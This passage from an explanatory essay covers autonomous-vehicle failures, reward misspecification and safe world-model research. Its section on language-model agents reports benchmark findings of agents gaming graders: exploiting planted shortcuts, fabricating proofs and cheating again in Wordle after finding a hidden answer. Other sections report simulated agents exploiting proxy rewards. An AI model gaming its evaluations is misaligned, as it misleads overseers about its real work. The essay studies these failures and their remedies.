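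Waymo explained one cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the school buses and stopped or began to stop, but then drove on while a bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In these cases, the software inferred that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

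The cars already had an instruction not to hold up buses, but the violations began only after a software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking someone during these encounters, and its existing priorities then required it to move.

This is much like the crosswalk example, in which a new detector led a car with the wrong priorities to stop braking. Here, though, Waymo doesn't report whether the new predictions were more accurate. If they were, better forecasting made the cars break the law more often. If the software was wrong about whether the car would block the bus, an even better forecast would have prevented the violation. Either way, better detection of the bus would not have helped, because the car had already detected it.

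Waymo changed the software's decision rule so that it no longer puts getting out of the way above waiting for a school bus. The update also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

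Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

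A car that could read the signals reliably would not have needed a person's answer. Even without better perception, the car could have avoided the violation by responding to uncertainty with a wait, until the arms folded in or a second person confirmed the answer. In the file-deletion example, the assistant was right to ask because the human knew something it didn't. Here the human's answer was wrong, and the car acted on it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker answered no.

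### The freeway closures of November 2026

Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing.

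The closure on Route 101 was one of several incidents. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes repeated intrusions into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then paused all freeway rides, its second such pause of the year. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

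The reports from mid-November do not give a technical cause. The cars may have missed the cones and signs, detected them but relied on a map that showed the lane as open, or recognized the closure and still chosen a path through it. Each of these failures would need a different fix.

The traffic break is harder to classify, even in principle. A car could perceive the patrol vehicles' positions and speeds perfectly and still treat them as slow traffic to overtake, if its world model did not include the fact that police driving this way want everyone to stay behind them. Better sensors would not supply that fact. Engineers could add it to the world model, or they could give the car a simple rule never to pass a police vehicle with its lights flashing.

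### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's driver-assistance software comes closer to a direct comparison of preferences, because the driver can choose a profile that sets how assertively the car drives. The profile changes the car's speed and how often it changes lanes, among other things, while the sensors and software version stay the same. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which its release notes described as faster than the existing Hurry profile and quicker to change lanes. NHTSA told Reuters that month that it was in contact with Tesla about the profile and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

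Shortly before Mad Max was released, the agency had opened a wider investigation after dozens of reports that Teslas using the software had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Because of that timing, the investigation is not evidence about the new profile. A car may also run a red light because it misread the signal, rather than because it prefers speed.

An earlier recall shows the role of preferences more clearly. Some of Tesla's driving profiles allowed a car to roll through an all-way stop at up to 9 km/h (5.6 mph) if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 vehicles to disable the feature, and reported that it knew of no crashes caused by it. Perfect perception would have made the rolling stops less dangerous, but the car would still have broken the law each time, because the software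 was working as Tesla had designed it.

None of this gives a crash rate for any profile. Such rates would need careful interpretation, because drivers who choose a fast profile may differ in where they drive and how closely they supervise the car.

### What a fleet's crash rate can show

Individual failures are weak evidence of how often a fleet causes harm. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. In its statement on the school-bus recall, quoted by Axios, Waymo claimed a twelvefold reduction, or about 92%, in crashes that injure pedestrians. Although these figures come from Waymo itself, they cover a great deal of driving and measure injuries directly, so they are good evidence that the whole system crashes less than people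 do in similar conditions.

They cannot show why. As a simple model, write the injury-crash rate as

rate = h × m × r

where h is the number of hazards a car meets per million miles, m is the chance that it fails to recognize a hazard in time, and r is the chance that such a failure injures someone. Perception and forecasting mainly affect m. The planner mainly affects r, because a car that drives slowly and keeps its distance has more room for error, and it can also reduce h by avoiding risky maneuvers.

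The made-up figures below show three ways to reach the same 82% reduction.

| Driver | Hazards per million miles (h) | Chance of missing one (m) | Chance that a miss causes injury (r) | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Car with better perception | 100 | 0.36% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Car with more cautious planning | 100 | 2% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Car with some of each | 100 | 0.85% | 21.2% | 0.18 |

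A regulator who saw only the last column could not tell the three cars apart. The difference matters to their engineers because more cautious planning could still improve the first car a great deal, while the second would benefit more from better perception.

The crash rate also depends on other factors, including how other people drive. Robotaxis don't drink or fall asleep at the wheel, and a company can choose where and in what weather they operate. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. A more cautious planner could lead to more such crashes, as anti-lock brakes can.

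Injury rates also leave out dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. The school-bus violations after the August 2025 release caused no collisions, so they added nothing to Waymo's injury count. A new release can therefore make a fleet drive worse in one situation while its overall crash rate remains excellent. If that situation is rare, the overall rate may not show the problem for a long time.

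Companies could use their own logs to separate the effects of perception and planning by replaying each crash and near miss twice, once with the true state of the scene and the original planner, and once with the recorded perception and a more cautious planner. Uber came close to this when it simulated the Tempe crash with revised software. According to the NTSB, the new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 88 meters away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had changed the tracking, the path prediction and the emergency-braking rule, so the simulation could not show how much each change contributed.

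## Simulated agents with a flawed reward and better sensors

In a simulator, researchers can improve an agent's sensors while keeping its priorities fixed, and they can choose how those priorities are wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents to increase a number called a proxy reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that the agents never received. They made the agents more capable in four ways, including giving them better information about their surroundings, and measured how the true reward changed.

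### Four tasks and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it sets restrictions on a town. In the glucose task, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using noisy readings from a glucose monitor. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

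| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
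| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues tested the other three kinds of capability in one task each. In Riverraid, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the number of training steps. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, then made the steps finer. The proxy reward stayed about the same, while the true reward fell. They tested better observations in the pandemic task.

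True reward can fall without anyone getting hurt. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Their true reward fell because the researchers had defined it by the patient's expected costs, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, making health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized the price of insulin.

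### More testing in a simulated pandemic

The pandemic simulator comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). Simulated people move between homes, workplaces, schools and shops and infect one another. The agent acts as the government, and each day it raises, lowers or maintains restrictions, which have five levels. It can't observe who is infected and has to rely on test results, which include false positives and false negatives. When the simulator ran without restrictions, data from testing and hospital admissions understated the outbreak and lagged behind it.

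Pan and colleagues gave the agent better information by randomly testing a larger share of the population. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of social distancing, and the true reward also counted political cost. This omission was large, at least in the version used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). That proxy gave infections a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01, and the true reward added political cost with a weight of 10.

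As testing increased, the true reward tended to fall, while the proxy reward showed no clear effect. Pan and colleagues describe the drop as slight and plot it without giving the values.

The behavior of their larger networks suggests a cause. These networks imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before intensive care units filled up, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. But strict rules can provoke unrest when there are few visible signs of disease. More testing probably has a similar effect because it reveals an outbreak sooner, although the researchers describe early restrictions only for the larger networks. If so, the better-informed agent was no worse for public health, and the loss came from the risk of unrest, which the designers cared about but had left out of the proxy.

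This is weak evidence that better sensing makes a flawed objective more dangerous. The drop was small, and the proxy reward didn't clearly rise, so there is little sign that the agent used the extra information to exploit the proxy. When several policies have about the same proxy reward, the agent has no reason to prefer the one with the lowest political cost, so a change in its information could move the true reward either way. More testing can also change the epidemic itself, because people who test positive may be asked to stay home under the simulator's rules.

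Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained some agents on the proxy reward and others on the true reward in three of the same simulators. They compared both groups with a base policy that imitated ordinary behavior, such as human-like driving or a mix of real and hand-written pandemic strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

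| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward with a penalty for departing from the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the pandemic task, with no change in sensors, the agent trained on the proxy reward did far worse than the imitator, and the agent trained on the true reward did far better.

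### The car that stopped merging

The traffic task shows how a small gap between two rewards can produce a sudden change in behavior. Cars must merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

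In a made-up example, 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, every car averages 20 m/s. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the one behind it, the highway cars can travel at 25 m/s, and the proxy, average speed, rises by an eighth to 22.5 m/s. Over 1 km, the highway cars take 40 seconds instead of 50, but the two ramp cars never arrive. After ten minutes, the average travel time is already 96 seconds and still rising.

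There is little middle ground between joining the highway and staying off it, so the true reward drops sharply when the agent switches. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that it is hard to predict from earlier trends. They tried to detect such switches by comparing a network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. None of the three detectors they report in detail worked reliably. On the pandemic task, the detectors scored 45%, 60% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

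### Why more optimization can start to hurt

Average speed is a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that the two rewards were correlated under human-like driving. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so their driving provides almost no evidence of how well the proxy works in that situation, and an agent optimizing average speed can end up there. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but an agent optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

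Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically when the damage begins. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They describe a policy π by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If η(s, a) is that frequency and R(s, a) is the reward, the policy's total expected reward is

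J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point in space, and the points that some policy can reach form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

Training on the proxy is like starting somewhere inside the solid and moving in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this movement raises both at first. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid and can only continue along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

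A simplified version of the merging task has two quantities: x, how smoothly cars merge, which can't exceed 1, and y, how much the agent blocks the ramp, which can't exceed 2. The proxy reward is 3x + y and the true reward is 3x − y, so the angle between their gradients is about 37°. Starting from x = y = 0, the proxy rises most steeply when x increases three times as fast as y. The true reward rises too, reaching about 2.67 when x is 1 and y is 1/3. Merging can't get any smoother after that, so the agent can raise the proxy further only by blocking the ramp more. When y reaches 2, the proxy has risen from 3.33 to 5 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

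Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. In the example, that threshold is about 1.9. The gain is 3.16 on the first stretch and 1 along the face, so the rule stops training at the peak. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10° would set the threshold at 0.55, and training would continue past the peak.

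The researchers tested this account in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their algorithm computed policies from each environment's exact transition probabilities, so the agents had perfect world models and the falls came entirely from the gap between the two rewards. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

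Although the account assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world, it suggests that better sensors enlarge the solid, because the agent can still carry out every policy it could before, along with some new ones. The optimizer can then go further in the proxy's direction, which may help or hurt the designers, as in the earlier example of the contractor who learns when an inspector is coming.

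### When both rewards rise

Giving agents larger networks made them more capable without lowering the true reward in four of the nine cases in the first table. In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they steered better and survived much longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. Both rewards rose, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them collect the survival reward without flying.

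A richer world model can also make it easier to write a good objective. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe a robot truck that leaks oil and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can avoid this only if its world model represents oil on the ground. It can then try to keep other creatures' paths open even when the user's goal specifies only the truck's destination. But Klassen and colleagues expect learned models to make incomplete goals more common, because people who did not build the model by hand may not know what it contains or think through what could go wrong.

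Other remedies limit how much the agent relies on the proxy. The penalty in the table of true rewards discourages an agent from visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where even the best variant closed only about a fifth. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. Liu and colleagues train the agent to do well under the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy, which improved its worst-case results.

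*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when the agent's own value estimates disagree or when human raters do. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. It relies on the reward being most uncertain where it is most wrong. That may not hold if the reward leaves out something like political cost, because raters who all forget the same thing will agree.

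### Language-model agents and flawed graders

Language-model agents face a similar problem when software grades their work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a grader can give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one. They argue that stronger optimization pushes models toward whichever is easier to produce. Recent measurements do not show that cheating simply increases with capability.

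In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.5% and 86.2% of tasks and never exploited a flaw. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and had an exploit rate of 0.9%. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test built on programming problems, also found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less. Models cheated far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but the test had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones.

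*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found much more cheating. Judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Cheating was less common with larger datasets, which make it easier to do well honestly.

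The type of training may matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer any general effect of scale, because models differ in training, prompting and architecture as well as size.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of what a model knows about its surroundings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer, because it follows the same model through ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a memory of the earlier games. The answer is hidden where the model can find it. Models often played several games before finding it, and once they had used it to cheat, they almost always cheated again. They learned about the environment from game to game without any further training. Remembering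 that they had cheated may also have encouraged them to repeat it, so knowledge may not explain the whole effect. Still, a model that doesn't cheat in a short test may simply not have found out how.

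## Safety constraints on a learned world model

The agent in the pandemic simulator did badly because its proxy reward left out something the designers cared about. Designers who include every kind of harm must still decide how heavily to weigh it against progress, and the outcome at the crosswalk depended heavily on that weight. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them count harm separately, as a cost, and limit the total instead of choosing a weight.

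### Reward within a cost limit

The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. Training usually works with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d )

The multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy using the current λ, then raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

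Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast (reward 30, cost 50), moderately (reward 26, cost 10) or slowly (reward 20, cost 1), and the cost limit is 2. Let λ be the penalty per unit of cost. Driving fast is best when λ is zero, driving moderately becomes best once λ passes 0.1, and driving slowly becomes best once λ passes about 0.67. Training finds λ, so the designer only has to choose the limit.

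A limit on harm also caps how much harm better information can add. Suppose the crosswalk car may hit someone in at most 0.1% of approaches. If it drove on whenever the 95% detector flagged nothing, it would hit someone in 0.5% of approaches, so it may drive on in only a fifth of those cases. A new detector can still raise the collision rate from zero, but only to 0.1%. This works only if the car estimates its collision risk correctly, and that estimate comes from its world model.

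### How SafeDreamer works

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a cost limit to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains on its predictions. They tested the modified agent mainly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach targets, press buttons or push boxes. A robot incurs a cost when it hits an obstacle or enters a hazardous area.

The agent first acts and records what it observed, what it did, and the reward and cost that followed. It uses these records to train a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Other parts of the network learn to reconstruct the image and to predict reward and cost. Two more networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost that would follow after a short prediction ends.

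One version of SafeDreamer plans before every move. It simulates 500 random action sequences of 15 steps each, scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a whole episode, and compares the result with a limit. With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a sequence with a predicted cost of 0.02 passes because its scaled cost is about 1.3 (0.02 / 15 × 1,000), while a sequence with a predicted cost of 0.05 fails at about 3.3. If enough sequences pass, the agent ranks those by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all the sequences by lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones. After six rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan.

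Another version trains a policy on sequences generated by the world model, using the multiplier to penalize predicted cost, so the robot can later act without a search.

Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 in the camera-based tasks because the model might predict a small cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, the planner could then reject every plan.

### What the limit changed

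SafeDreamer and DreamerV3 use the same kind of world model but have different objectives. On FormulaOne, a racetrack task in Safety-Gymnasium, SafeDreamer's average cost per episode was 99% lower than DreamerV3's (0.43 versus 56.4), and its reward was 21% lower (25.3 versus 32.2). In a separate racing game where the cost counted skids, SafeDreamer's cost was 0.04 versus 580, and its reward was less than 2% lower. The world models were not identical, because SafeDreamer's also learned to predict cost and each agent learned from its own driving. But most of the difference in cost is probably due to DreamerV3 having no reason to avoid the obstacles.

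The quality of the world model also mattered. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct images, SafeDreamer's cost no longer fell. In another task, a larger latent state led to a bigger drop in cost. Even with exact predictions, though, one comparison agent struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. It planned with the simulator itself, but looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs.

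*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a different kind of world model. Its agent, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2, which has no cost limit. SPOWL learns a cautious policy and uses the planner's action only if its predicted reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its predicted cost is no higher. The table shows four of the paper's seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

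| Task | Cost, TD-MPC2 | Cost, SPOWL | Reward, TD-MPC2 | Reward, SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach targets | 52.3 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Reach targets among more hazards | 179.0 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| Press buttons among moving obstacles | 103.3 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 10.0 |
| Reach targets with a four-legged robot | 70.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

Cost fell by about 95% or more in all seven tasks, while reward fell by 2% to 70%. SPOWL did not become safer just by doing less, because even in the button task, where it lost the most reward, its cost per unit of reward fell from about 3.1 to 0.5. SafeDreamer, which Latyshev and colleagues also tested, had zero cost with the four-legged robot but a reward of only 0.2, so it avoided cost by doing very little of the task.

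These agents learn about costs by incurring them. In the first task in the table, SPOWL averaged a cost of 0.0133 per step over 5 million training steps, or about 66,000 in total. That is about a quarter of TD-MPC2's total, but it would still be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

### Safety filters

A safety filter can learn from recordings instead. It runs alongside a controller, either another program or a person operating the robot, and overrides only the actions it predicts to be dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that works on the latent states of a world model. The paper includes tests on a real robot arm and covers harms that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. With a later version, *AnySafe* (2025), a user can supply an image at run time to specify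 what to avoid.

In simplified form, the filter learns a value

V(z) = min { l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z is the latent state, z′ is the predicted state after action a, and l(z) is a learned score that is negative when something has gone wrong. V is therefore the worst score the robot will reach even if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If the proposed action leads to a value below a small threshold, a backup policy takes over. The filter leaves the controller's own objective alone, so researchers can run the same controller with and without it.

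### Plans that look safer than they are

Both planners and filters act on predicted outcomes, and a search for the best predicted outcome tends to select one that the model has predicted too favorably. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each carry a 5% risk of a crash. Its risk estimates are correct on average but typically off by about 2 percentage points. The plan with the lowest estimate will usually appear to carry almost no risk, although its true risk is 5%. Comparing more plans makes this underestimate larger on average.

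*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert et al., 2023) describes the same problem in training, where policies learn to exploit errors in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. It traces how an error can pass through six stages: data, memory, prediction, planning, action, and the feedback that updates the model.

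*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model that had never been trained on a car entering a certain obstacle. For that case, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter trained on its predictions would overestimate the safety of driving into the obstacle. The paper's remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid.

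Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed. An ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe to 20%. Compared with no filter, UNISafe increased the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1% to 8%, but it also increased safe successes from 58% to 72%. The team then replayed 50 failed attempts at Jenga on a real arm, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

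Networks can also make similar predictions that are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks still made similar predictions, so it detected nothing unusual and the car crashed. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. If recent errors have been large, it computes V for a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest value.

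This filter and three others were tested in 480 runs on a real robot arm, which replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. A miss counted as a failure. When the world model received its camera images late, this filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. It is cautious at first, while it has little data, but after that it allows for an error only once it has observed one. That may be too late if the first error causes the harm.

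### Accuracy where decisions turn

A model can also be accurate on average and wrong at the few moments that decide the outcome. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). World models are usually trained to give high probability to recorded transitions, while planners use them to maximize reward. This training doesn't distinguish errors that affect the planner's choices from errors that don't.

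Researchers trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behavior tended to yield more reward, but accuracy on data covering the full range of situations had no clear relationship to reward.

In another experiment, they looked for a model that was accurate but poor for control. They started with a pole-balancing model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the validation data slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the model had a large effect on control. This shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

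A standard bound, which Wei and colleagues discuss, shows how little average accuracy guarantees:

|predicted return − true return| ≤ [ √2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × ( √ε_m + 2√ε_π )

The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. The model's average error on its training data is ε_m, and ε_π limits how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences. With γ = 0.99, the fraction in front is about 14,000 times R_max. Even if the policy doesn't change, guaranteeing the return to within 1% of its maximum would require an average error of about 0.000000005. The second term covers the danger that a planner finds a plan unlike those in the data. The same bound applies to cost, with the largest cost per step in place of R_max.

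Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This helped the planner learn from small datasets, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that address the mismatch and sorted their remedies into four groups. One group adjusts for differences between the training data and the situations the policy will meet. Another derives the training of the model and the policy from a single probabilistic problem. A third trains the model through the planner, so that an error counts according to its effect on reward. The fourth and most common approach trains the model to predict only what is needed to estimate future reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that the mismatch is often tolerable while an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when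 its environment changes.

These remedies target reward, which may not be enough for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that predicts only reward can discard hazards that don't affect reward. SPOWL avoids this by training its model to predict safety cost as well. Adding image-style reconstruction to SPOWL lowered its reward without making it safer, whereas SafeDreamer needed reconstruction to reduce its safety cost. This may be because SPOWL received direct measurements of its surroundings, while SafeDreamer had to find the hazards in camera images.

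*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how a hazard can disappear from a learned world model. A planner steered a ball through a simulated maze containing a block that was visible only in the camera images. The researchers built three safety filters. The first used the latent state of a world model trained for prediction, the second used the same type of model trained to predict safety labels as well, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

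They then tested the filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the prediction model distinguished none of the pairs, because the model's latent state left out the block. The filter on the jointly trained model distinguished 10%, and the one with the separate encoder distinguished 86%. Despite the 2% average, the filter on the prediction model accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder.

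| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| On the prediction model | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| On the jointly trained model | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| With a separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first two filters prevented most collisions by stopping the ball so often that it seldom reached its goal. With the separate encoder, the ball progressed normally but hit walls a few more times. Since the planner and its world model stayed the same, the gain came from better perception of one hazard. The experiment covers only one simulated maze, and the researchers trained each of the first two models only once.

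### Three proposals for safer AI

Several prominent proposals extend the same idea to much more capable systems. SafeDreamer's planner is a small working example of LeCun's design, which searches for plans that satisfy guardrail objectives. Because the guardrails apply to every plan, the agent doesn't need to have learned good behavior for each situation. But they protect only against harm they can detect. A guardrail that relies on a learned latent state can't account for a block missing from that state, and a stronger search is more likely to find a plan whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

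"Guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024, aims to prove that an AI system meets safety requirements. It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. For a delivery robot, the verifier might prove that the chance of hitting anyone on a given route is below one in a million. The main objection is that the proof applies to the real street only if the model is accurate. If the model omits people stepping out from behind vans, the robot can still be dangerous even though the proof is valid. The approach is most convincing where engineers already have good models and can define harm precisely. Nobody has a comparable model of how people would respond to a persuasive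 message, for example, or an agreed definition of the harm it might do.

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have no goals. It would form theories that explain its data, weigh them by probability and answer questions. It could also serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Researchers have begun to give predictions to language-model agents in a similar way.

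Critics object that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask which action would most likely achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Using the system only as a guardrail avoids this but brings back the selection problem, because an agent that tries enough actions will eventually find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio proposes considering many theories at once, so that gaps in the evidence produce uncertainty, which leads to caution. UNISafe's networks are a much cruder version of this, and on the slippery road they all missed the danger. Considering many theories helps only if at least one that predicts the harm retains enough probability to make the system cautious.

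## Language models as robot planners

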